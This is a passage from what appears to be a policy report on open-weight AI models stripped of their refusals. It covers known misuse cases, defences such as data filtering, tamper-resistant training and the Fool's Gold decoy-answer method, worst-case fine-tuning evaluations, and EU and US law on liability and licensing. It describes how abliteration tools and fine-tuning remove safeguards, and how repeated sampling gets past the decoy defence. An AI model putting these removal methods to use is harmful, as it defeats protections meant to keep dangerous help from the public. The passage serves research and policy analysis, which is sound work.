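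There is less evidence of extremist use. Tech Against Terrorism found one chatbot that a self-described National Socialist had made from a model without safeguards. He sold access for $14.88, a reference to neo-Nazi number codes. According to LBC, the chatbot answered questions about making explosives and biological toxins. It is not known how many people bought access or what they did with it.

According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism's report found no evidence, apart from this chatbot, that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models. This presumably refers only to altered models, because the organisation also keeps a list of more than 30 public cases in which AI helped with a real plot or attack (Tech Against Terrorism, 2026). The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths.

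At least one of the deadliest cases involved an ordinary closed model. In November 2025, a car bomb killed at least a dozen people near the Red Fort in Delhi. According to a report quoted in The National, a member of the group behind it had used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives. The attack might still have succeeded without ChatGPT, since he also had YouTube and may have had other sources.

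In January 2026, the Counter Extremism Project's *The risks of "uncensored" AI in the hands of terrorists* described another alleged use of an altered model, in which a user in a chat group supporting Islamic State questioned an "uncensored AI" about explosives. The account doesn't establish whether the answers were correct or whether the user planned to act on them.

The small number of known cases is only weak evidence that extremists rarely use altered models. OpenAI can search its records after an attack and give them to the police. When someone runs an altered model on a laptop, no provider keeps such records, so investigators may learn about it only if they seize the laptop.

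## Can developers build safeguards that survive modification?

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights. If the developer instead keeps the model from learning that knowledge, an attacker has to find the material and train the model on it.

No known safeguard stops a modifier who has enough data and time. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make harmful modification not worth the effort. By that standard, filtering the training data seems to be the best defence so far, though it only works for some kinds of knowledge. Training a finished model to resist tampering has mostly failed under independent testing. A 2026 proposal to make altered models give wrong answers is more promising,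 but it could mislead people who mean no harm.

### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model is a longer-lasting safeguard than training it to refuse. The researchers, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and the same amount of training. The models differed mainly in whether their training data included texts relevant to biological weapons.

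Their filter had two stages. Software first searched every document for a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". About 92 percent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small language model then estimated whether each remaining document was about dangerous biology or ordinary science. Because the word search needed little computing power and handled most documents, filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more of the terms, including harmless ones.

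The researchers tested the models with questions about fairly harmless biology that is related to weapons. They dropped questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. Guessing was a problem on the original test, where always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent. In a harder version that didn't show the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

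The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps (rounds of adjustment to the weights), over ten times as much training as earlier defences had withstood.

The filtered models also still lacked knowledge of dangerous biology after further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative defence that disrupts a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. An insurer that fine-tunes a filtered model on old emails is therefore unlikely to restore dangerous biology knowledge by accident, though it may still weaken the model's refusals.

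These were small models that nobody had tried to make competitive, and a better attack might have recovered more. Two experiments in 2026 tried to improve on simple filtering. Both tried to remove medical knowledge, as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of biology.

Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Such a filter could remove a mention of salmonella from an article about hydroponic farming and keep the rest. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. It scored near chance on medical exam questions, and one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models that worry experts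 are far larger than any in these experiments.

Filtering a subject out of a model's training data may make it harder for the model to learn to refuse questions about that subject. Rathi and Radford tested this by giving their filtered models some refusal training. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions at about twice the rate of the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Developers who want a model to lack knowledge of a subject and still refuse the right questions may therefore need to filter tokens rather than whole documents.

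In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model slightly worse at predicting medical text. For a model of about 1 billion parameters, it then took 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning on medical papers to match an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. After a longer attack, however, the model was no worse at medical questions than one with token-level filtering.

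100,000 tokens is roughly the length of a novel, which makes filtering look much weaker than it did in *Deep Ignorance*. But the experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the words of a medical paper, and a model can probably get better at that partly by picking up the style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions. A buyer can't tell from either number how much training a commercial model's safeguards would survive.

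### What a filter can keep out

Filtering training data works best on precise knowledge that appears in relatively few documents. For example, the details of how a particular virus mutates are mostly in specialist papers, and a model that wasn't trained on those papers is unlikely to get the details right. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering worked for biology but has done little to stop models from producing toxic language or complying with requests to help with crimes, neither of which depends on particular facts.

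Coding is a harder case, because defenders and intruders need the same skills. Removing everything that could help a hacker would also remove much of what makes the model useful. Casper and colleagues treat separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question.

An experiment at OpenAI suggests why a narrow filter might not be enough. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to be as good at hacking as they could make it. Most of its remaining failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on good approaches too soon. If that is typical, models will get better at hacking as they get better at other long tasks, even if their training data includes no hacking manuals.

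A filter also has to remove nearly all of the relevant material. OpenAI cut several sets of biology texts in gpt-oss's training data by about half. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in this way, so the remaining half was evidently enough.

Filtering too narrowly may also fail. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out whole fields of science has given durable protection, but filtering out a narrower scientific topic has not. One possible reason is that models can work out the missing facts from related ones.

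### When the user supplies the information

A model whose training data was filtered to remove dangerous information can still use that information if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, even though they had not learned the facts in training. A model connected to a search tool could find such passages without a user supplying them.

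O'Brien and colleagues note that this weakness matters less if the information is easy to find, because a person could look it up without the model. But a model that explains a paper would still help people who could find the paper but not understand it.

Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at answering these questions, even when they were given the passage. So the two defences partly make up for each other's weaknesses. But none of the defences held when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied passages.

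### Tamper-resistant training and unlearning

Developers have to filter training data before they train a model, and retraining a large model is very expensive, so they would like a way to protect models they already have.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. One common method, RMU, is designed to push the model's internal activity towards random noise when the input concerns the unwanted subject, while leaving everything else unchanged. In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates an attack on the model, checks what the attacker would get, and adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective.

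These defences share two aims, as Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, explain: the model should do little harm even after an attack, and it should remain good at harmless work. In simplified form, the developer is trying to solve this problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{a \in A}\ H(a(\theta)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(\theta) \ge U_0 - \varepsilon$$

Here θ is the weights the developer releases, and *A* is the set of modifications the developer wants them to withstand. *H* measures how harmful the model is after a modification *a*. The developer looks for weights that keep *H* low even after the worst modification in *A*. *U* measures the model's ordinary ability, which may fall by at most a small amount, ε, from its original level, *U*₀.

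Building safeguards that survive modification is difficult in large part because developers can train only against modifications they have thought of and have the resources to simulate, while an attacker can use any modification.

Attackers also want the modified model to remain capable, because a model that complies with every request but can no longer answer chemistry questions correctly is little use to them. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only if the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than a tenth.

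Researchers who propose these defences often report that their methods resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. A review cited in *TamperBench* puts the best result confirmed by outside teams at only several hundred steps. Independent tests have broken several of the defences.

Such safeguards may still be useful against milder changes. Hossain and colleagues tested a weak attack with at most 64 training steps, in which only 2 percent of the examples were harmful. A defence called Booster cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had tuned Booster against this attack, and it helped a Llama model much less, cutting its score from 0.56 to 0.41. A company whose fine-tuning data happens to include a few harmful examples is in much the same position as the weak attacker, so such a defence could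 help against accidental damage.

### Making an altered model untrustworthy

In *Fool's Gold* (2026), Mark Russinovich of Microsoft assumes that attackers will remove a model's refusals and tries to make the result useless to them. He trained models to behave normally until someone abliterates them, and then to answer dangerous questions fluently but wrongly.

Russinovich simulated abliteration during training. With the simulation on, he trained the model to give answers containing a crucial mistake, such as a wrong quantity or temperature. With it off, he trained the model to keep refusing dangerous requests and to answer harmless ones as before. A trial with harmless text showed that a model can learn to behave very differently before and after abliteration. He taught a model to produce a marker phrase only after abliteration, and the phrase appeared in 0.55 percent of its responses before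 the change and 99.98 percent afterwards.

He then tested the full defence on eight models, using requests about chemical and biological hazards. Seven met the targets he had set in advance. GPT-4.1 judged that between 51 and 90 percent of those seven models' answers to new requests after abliteration contained a mistake that would make the procedure fail.

Abliterated models make such mistakes even without a defence, so the increase is more informative than the total. The increase ranged from 27 to 84 percentage points across the seven models. It was smallest for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which made a fatal mistake in 45 percent of its answers without the defence.

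An attacker can ask the same question many times and combine the answers. With 64 attempts per question, this recovered a fully correct procedure for about 8 percent of questions with Qwen3-14B and 62.5 percent with Qwen3.5-27B. These rates are rough because each model was tested on only 24 questions, but failing on most questions would still be a serious weakness in a defence.

The defence also works only if the attacker can't get a clean copy of the model, so it can't protect a model whose ordinary weights are already public. A developer would probably defeat the defence by also publishing the version of the model from before its refusal training. It also doesn't affect jailbreaks, because the deception is meant to begin only after someone has altered the model.

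Decoy answers could badly mislead legitimate users. A laboratory's safety officer might download an abliterated model because the original refuses to discuss toxic gases. If the model gives a confident answer with one wrong figure, the officer may act on it and put people in danger. Researchers abliterated a military version of gpt-oss-20b so that soldiers would get straight answers, and a soldier asking about a chemical weapon would be poorly served by a decoy.

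Customers who do not modify the model face less risk. Russinovich rejected versions whose answers to harmless questions changed too much before abliteration, though two of the seven successful models passed that check only narrowly. He does not claim that the wrong answers are safe. A faulty procedure can injure the person who tries it, and he says safe deployment would need much better supervision of the decoys.

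A developer could warn people on the model card, since Russinovich assumes attackers may know about the defence. But a redistributor may leave the warning out, and someone using the altered model through another company's service may never see the card.

### Estimating the worst case before release

A developer also needs to know whether a model is safe enough to publish if its safeguards fail. It can test this by modifying the model as an attacker would and measuring what the model can then do. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025.

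OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. It also asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI defines High capability in biology as giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

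Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on computing, who could collect specialist data but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero with little loss of ability. Then they trained one version on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles, mostly of school and college difficulty.

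The biology training raised the model's scores considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing. But on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, it still scored below o3, a closed model that the company had rated below High. The altered model was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and slightly better than DeepSeek's R1-0528.

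The hacking training made little difference. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so the training had no refusals to remove. Without hints, the altered version completed none of the simulated network attacks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field.

OpenAI found that on most biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b. It had not given the competing models the hostile training it gave gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. If so, releasing gpt-oss added even less to attackers' capabilities than it appeared to.

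This is a much better test than asking the unaltered model dangerous questions and counting its refusals. But it only estimates what attackers could do with the methods of August 2025. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and did not try training the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. If someone later finds a better method, OpenAI can't recall the copies people already have. Casper and colleagues say people were downloading the model over 3 million times a month.

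Comparing each new model with existing ones can also hide a gradual increase in danger. Five successive releases could each add little enough risk to pass the test, but add a great deal together. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and advise developers to consider absolute risk too.

The 2025 cybersecurity results were reassuring mainly because the model was weak. Kimi K3, released about a year later, could carry out much of a different simulated network attack with its safeguards intact. Running OpenAI's exercise on a model like that could well produce a worrying result. Such tests protect people only if the developer is willing to withhold the weights, whether or not governments require the testing.

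### What each defence costs attackers and customers

An attacker trying to undo filtering will find the right texts harder to get than the computing power. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which many hobbyists could afford to rent. But O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology papers they used came from a project that had cost over $200,000, including its test questions, and that assembling truly dangerous material would probably take rarer expertise. That difficulty might stop an amateur but not a government laboratory. Someone who already has the one paper they need can avoid the expense by pasting it into the prompt.

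Customers lose whatever knowledge the filter removes. Losing virology wouldn't matter to a bank, but it would to a vaccine researcher. Filtering may also weaken a model in related subjects. In both 2026 experiments, removing medicine made the models somewhat worse at biology. The researcher can make up for the missing knowledge as an attacker would, by giving the model the papers she wants it to use. This is less convenient than using a model that already has the knowledge, but she doesn't have to modify the model.

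Tamper-resistant training currently slows a capable attacker somewhat, but it can make the model much less accurate for customers. Hossain and colleagues found that a Llama model hardened with a method called TAR scored about 18 percent on a general test, compared with about 45 percent for the original. Some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Few companies would accept that loss for a safeguard that a determined attacker can still remove.

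*Fool's Gold* forces an attacker to check every important detail. An attacker who asked the defended Qwen3-14B every question 64 times, and could verify each proposed value, would still have recovered a complete procedure for only about 42 percent of the questions. People who modify the model for legitimate reasons must do the same checking if they ask about hazardous chemistry or biology, and they are less likely than an attacker to suspect that the answers are wrong.

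If a developer tests a modified version of its model before release and then publishes the weights, the testing doesn't make an attacker's work any harder. If the developer withholds the weights, the attacker has to use a different model, but hospitals and law firms also lose one they could have run in their own buildings.

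## Who is responsible for a model after someone else has modified it?

When someone uses a modified model to cause harm, the law currently holds that person responsible in most cases, or a company that sold a product built on the model. Laws written specifically for AI models mostly cover large developers and almost never apply to someone who only removes a model's refusals. General liability and criminal law can cover everyone involved, but courts have barely started applying them to AI, let alone to modified models.

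Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of Meta's Llama 3.3, and releases the weights. A startup fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens so that it stops refusing requests. An inference provider runs the startup's version on its own servers, and a bank pays for access so that it can test its customer-service agent. One company may fill two of these roles. Abliteration, for example, both modifies a Chinese model and sells access to it.

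### The developer's duties in the EU

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", meaning whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language. Training the example model took about 63 times that many. When the developer uploads it to Hugging Face for download in the EU, the developer becomes its provider, wherever the developer is based. Hosting the model does not make Hugging Face its provider.

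A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer who releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to provide the technical documentation, inform other companies or appoint a representative, but still needs the copyright policy and the summary.

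This exemption covers only some of the models commonly called "open source". The licence must let anyone use, alter and share the model, which rules out research-only licences. It also rules out licences that require companies with very many users to get separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences do above 700 million users a month. A developer that offers its model only through its own paid website can't claim the exemption either.

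None of these duties concerns refusals. A provider has to assess and reduce a model's dangers only if the model has "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. Training the example model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so unless the Commission designated it, the Act's rules for models would have let the developer release it without any refusal training.

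Open-source developers lose their exemption for models above 10²⁵ operations and must evaluate those models, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. ChinaTalk estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest Chinese release, which would put it above the threshold.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers, test their models and order them to reduce risks. It can fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to recall a model from the market, but recalling an open-weight model would only stop new downloads from the provider's own page. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

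### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the AI Act, a modified model can count as a new model with a new provider, but the Act doesn't say how large the modification must be. The European Commission considers a modifier to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission's FAQ still gave this figure in April 2026, and said that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

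For many language models, a simple formula gives the approximate number of operations:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Here *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. For the example model:

- Training the original took 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
- A third of that, the threshold, is 2.1 × 10²⁴.
- The startup's fine-tuning took 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹.

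The startup used one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. The model's size cancels out of the comparison, so to become a provider the startup would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, a third as many as the developer did, which takes far more compute than abliteration.

If a modifier doesn't know how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². The startup would still be at about 1/800 of that. But a company that trained the example model on 100 billion tokens of its own documents would exceed the fixed threshold while staying far below the ordinary one. The test can therefore be much stricter for a developer's customers if the developer doesn't disclose how much computation it used.

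The rules are harder to apply to merged models. In its guidance on identifying models with systemic risk, the European Commission tells developers to include the computation used to produce all the weights they combined. Merging two unrelated models the size of the example would give a total of 1.26 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the systemic-risk threshold, even though the merging itself takes very little computation. But most merges combine models derived from the same original, and it is unclear whether their shared training would count twice.

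### Why the test misses the removal of refusals

The amount of computation is a reasonable guide to how much a model has learned, but a poor guide to how much its responses to criminal requests have changed. Under the Commission's compute criterion, whoever abliterated the copy of Llama 3.1 8B that did so badly on Tech Against Terrorism's test almost certainly did not become a provider.

The European Commission has good reasons for using computation as the test anyway. A company can usually work out how much computation it used from records it already has, whereas measuring a change in safety would require tests that nobody has agreed on. A test based on effects could also catch the wrong people. The insurer that accidentally weakened a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on old emails might become a provider without knowing it. Because the threshold scales with the original model, it treats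 modifiers of small and large models alike. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the threshold today, but expects more to do so as modifiers use more computation.

Lowering the threshold would also have a limited effect, because a modifier who becomes the provider of an ordinary model only has to document the modification and its training data. The startup would have to describe how it removed the refusals, but it could leave the model complying with every request.

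The threshold matters more for models with systemic risk, because a modifier who crossed it would have to assess and reduce the dangers. The Commission argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. By the same reasoning, the provider should foresee small, familiar modifications such as abliteration, which has already produced thousands of models on Hugging Face. Developers of powerful open-weight models may therefore already have a duty in the EU to do worst-case testing like OpenAI's for gpt-oss, though this is an inference from the Commission's reasoning.

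The one-third figure isn't a guarantee for modifiers either, because it only indicates when a change is significant, and the guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission could argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computation the removal took. A company would have a strong reply, because the FAQ presents the threshold as the test itself.

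Many hobbyists are probably outside these rules because a model is on the EU market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Supplying a model for free can count, but someone who abliterates models for fun and earns nothing from them can argue that the activity isn't commercial.

### The inference provider and the bank

An inference provider that only runs the startup's file doesn't become the model's provider under the AI Act, because it hasn't developed a model. If it builds the model into a chatbot and sells that, it becomes the provider of an AI system, which has different duties, such as making sure people know they are talking to a machine. Heavier duties apply to systems used for certain purposes, such as screening job applicants, whether or not the model inside refuses requests. A bank that only uses the altered model to attack its own test system probably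 has few duties under the Act.

A company can also become a model's provider without changing the model. If the developer first supplies its model outside the EU and clearly rules out its use in the EU, but another company builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU anyway, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The company would then have more obligations under the AI Act than the startup that removed the refusals.

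### American state laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models, but all three set their threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, about 16 times the number used to train the example model. The laws therefore cover neither its developer nor the startup.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires the developer of a model above that threshold to publish basic information when it releases the model and to report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Making a model available for others to modify counts as deploying it, so these duties apply to open-weight releases as well as paid services.

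If the startup had altered a model above the computing threshold, its version would still be a "frontier model", because SB 53 adds the computation used for fine-tuning to that used for the original training. But the startup would not be a "frontier developer". That definition depends on the computing power the person "has used, or intends to use", and the startup used hardly any.

SB 53 requires developers to report unauthorised modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. If the developer's licence allows anyone to modify the model, a modification is hard to call unauthorised. The developer would still have to report harm on the scale the law calls catastrophic, such as a single incident in which expert-level help from the model with a biological weapon contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

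New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under this law too, a frontier developer is someone who has trained a frontier model, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that those negotiations aligned the law's coverage with California's. Someone who modifies a model is therefore very unlikely to be covered in New York either.

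Illinois's SB 315 is slightly less clear. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under a clause in an earlier version of the bill, an unaffiliated person's modified version of a model would not have made the original developer a frontier developer, and the modifier would have been one only if they met the definition with respect to that modified version. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) proposed deleting this clause, and the final law doesn't contain it.

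Opponents of the Illinois bill argued that its definitions could cover smaller companies adapting open-source models, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. The final version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold. This most naturally means that the person must have used that much computing power themselves, but a court could conceivably count the original developer's share too. Even then, a small startup would be exempt from the heaviest duties, including a yearly independent audit from 2028, because these apply only above $500 million in revenue. Someone harmed by an altered model couldn't sue under the law because only the state can, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

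A version of California's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered fine-tuned versions of very large models if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, about 700,000 times what the startup used. Lawmakers were evidently thinking of companies that make a model more capable.

Congress may replace part of this. As of late November 2026, no federal statute overrode state AI laws. The proposed FRONTIER Act would cover only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States could still apply their general laws and make rules for companies and people who use AI, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) explains. General law would remain the main source of responsibility for the startup, the inference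 provider and the bank.

### Product liability

The Commission's guidelines don't apply to liability law, so the startup can be far below the one-third threshold and still have to pay for harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness.

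Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. Where no product-safety rule sets a threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type and makes it more hazardous. Removing a model's refusals could well qualify.

Under the same definition, it also matters whether the manufacturer's original risk assessment foresaw the change. A developer that carefully tested what would happen if someone removed its model's refusals might therefore make it harder to treat the startup as a new manufacturer. It would be strange for a court to punish the developer for that care, but the wording allows that argument.

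The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects most hobbyists, but not a company that builds a hobbyist's model into a paid product. The directive also covers only harm to individuals, such as injury or damage to private property, so the bank couldn't use it to recover its own business losses.

An injured person would still have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Showing a defect may be difficult when a seller advertises that its model never refuses and the model works as advertised.

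Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbots heavily. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design. The judge also let claims proceed against Google, which the mother accused of supplying a component and helping to build it into the app. The parties later agreed to settle, so the court never made a final ruling on the claims. A developer that only posts its weights online, and has no part in what others build, is in a better legal position than Google was.

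### Negligence

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care and thereby causing foreseeable harm. An organisation that puts a chatbot in front of customers will struggle to blame the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

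If the bank let customers talk to the model with its refusals removed, and it encouraged one of them to harm himself, a court would ask why the bank had chosen that model. Its low price would be a poor justification, given how much researchers have published about what altered models will do. Using the model only for internal tests is much safer for customers, but if it attacked another company's network during a test, that company could sue the bank for failing to contain it.

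An inference provider's position depends heavily on what it knew. A provider that had no reason to suspect a customer is easier to defend than one that ignored repeated complaints about the same account. The startup and the developer are further from the harm, and courts are often reluctant to hold a supplier responsible for a crime that someone else freely chose to commit.

Lawmakers have tried to define when a model's original developer is responsible for harm caused by others. An early version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, would have held a developer responsible for harm by another person only if its activities made that harm "substantially easier or more likely". Critics could have argued that publishing the weights made misuse easier, and the developer could have replied that training the model to refuse made it harder. The final law replaced this version.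 A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would protect frontier developers from liability for critical harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if they meet conditions that include publishing a safety protocol. Neither text does much to clarify the liability of a startup that removes a model's refusals.

A contract can require the inference provider to cover the bank's losses, but it doesn't stop an injured customer from suing the bank.

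### Criminal law

A bank employee who uses the altered model to defraud customers commits fraud, just as he would if he had written the messages himself. Authorised testing is different because the legality of hacking generally depends on permission. The bank may attack its own systems, and a security firm may attack a client's with the client's agreement. Attacking a third party's systems still requires that party's permission, even if the model complies with the request.

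Whether a supplier has committed a crime usually depends on what it knew and intended. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply a program or data believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. Such a law could clearly apply to a seller who offers an altered model on a criminal forum. A startup that sells mainly to security testers has a much better defence, but that defence weakens if the startup keeps serving a customer after learning that the customer is breaking into other people's networks.

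American law generally does not hold a company liable for aiding its customers' crimes just because it knows that some of them are criminals. In the civil case *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely because Islamic State supporters used their services and the companies had done too little to remove them. An inference provider that treats all its customers alike could make the same argument. The argument would be weaker if the provider had designed or advertised its service for crime.

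### What licences can do

A developer can also set its own rules through the licence. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people use, alter and sell a model for almost any purpose. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0. Removing the refusals from either model doesn't breach its licence. Apache 2.0 requires people who modify a model to mark the files they have changed, which would help buyers trace the model's origins if everyone complied.

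Use-restricted licences forbid using a model for certain purposes. Meta's policies for Llama 3.2 and 3.3 ban many harmful uses and prohibit intentionally removing safety measures, so abliterating either model appears to breach its policy. Google's terms for Gemma 3 banned attempts to bypass the model's safety filters and required anyone who distributed the model, altered or not, to pass on the restrictions. Google dropped those restrictions for Gemma 4, which it released under Apache 2.0.

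A developer whose licence bans removing a model's refusals may lose the EU's open-source exemption. The European Commission accepts proportionate terms that restrict dangerous uses, but it expects the licence to let anyone alter the model freely. A term against using the model to build weapons meets both conditions, but it is less clear that a term against altering its refusals does, especially since a military or security team may have a legitimate reason to alter them.

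Licences are also difficult to enforce. The developer has to identify the modifier, who may be anonymous and in another country. Copyright may not protect model weights, because a computer process, not a human author, produces the numbers. The developer could rely on contract law instead, but someone who downloads an altered copy from a redistributor may never have agreed to the original terms.

In May 2026 the Financial Times and the security company Alice showed that a journalist could use Heretic, the free abliteration tool, to strip the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. The law firm Akerman describes how the companies responded. Google acknowledged that abliteration is a familiar problem for every open model. Meta would not comment directly and cited its policy of not releasing models that pose catastrophic risks unless it has taken measures to reduce those risks. GitHub,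 which hosts Heretic, defended keeping such code available, saying it has educational value and benefits security researchers.

None of these responses mentioned enforcing a licence, although Heretic's creator claims that people have used it to make over 3,500 altered models, downloaded 13 million times in total. No developer is publicly known to have sued anyone for removing a model's refusals. A licence may still influence a bank or an inference provider, which is easy to identify and has lawyers who read the terms, but it has done little to deter the people who make the altered models.

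## Where could governments and platforms intervene: at release, distribution or use?

Licences have done little to stop people from removing refusals from models, so any effective limit would have to come from governments or the platforms that host them. They could act before a developer publishes a model's weights, when websites distribute altered copies, or when a company runs a copy for paying customers.

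Only action before release can keep a dangerous model from everyone, but it also keeps the model from hospitals and security teams. Deleting altered copies from a website makes them harder to find but does not remove copies people already have. Rules for inference providers would not cover anyone who runs a model privately, though they could still matter for the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run them. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several ways to control releases, but none had become law.

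### The July 2026 letter against restricting open weights

The argument about release intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the shock in Silicon Valley at how close the Chinese model came to the best American ones. Some Trump administration officials reportedly wanted to limit the use of Chinese models, and the Commerce Department had considered blocking access to them the year before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026).

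On 24 July a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that 76 companies had signed by the following Monday, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. The signatories include Nvidia, Google, Meta, Hugging Face and OpenAI, which signed later, as well as Venice and Featherless, which sell access to uncensored models.

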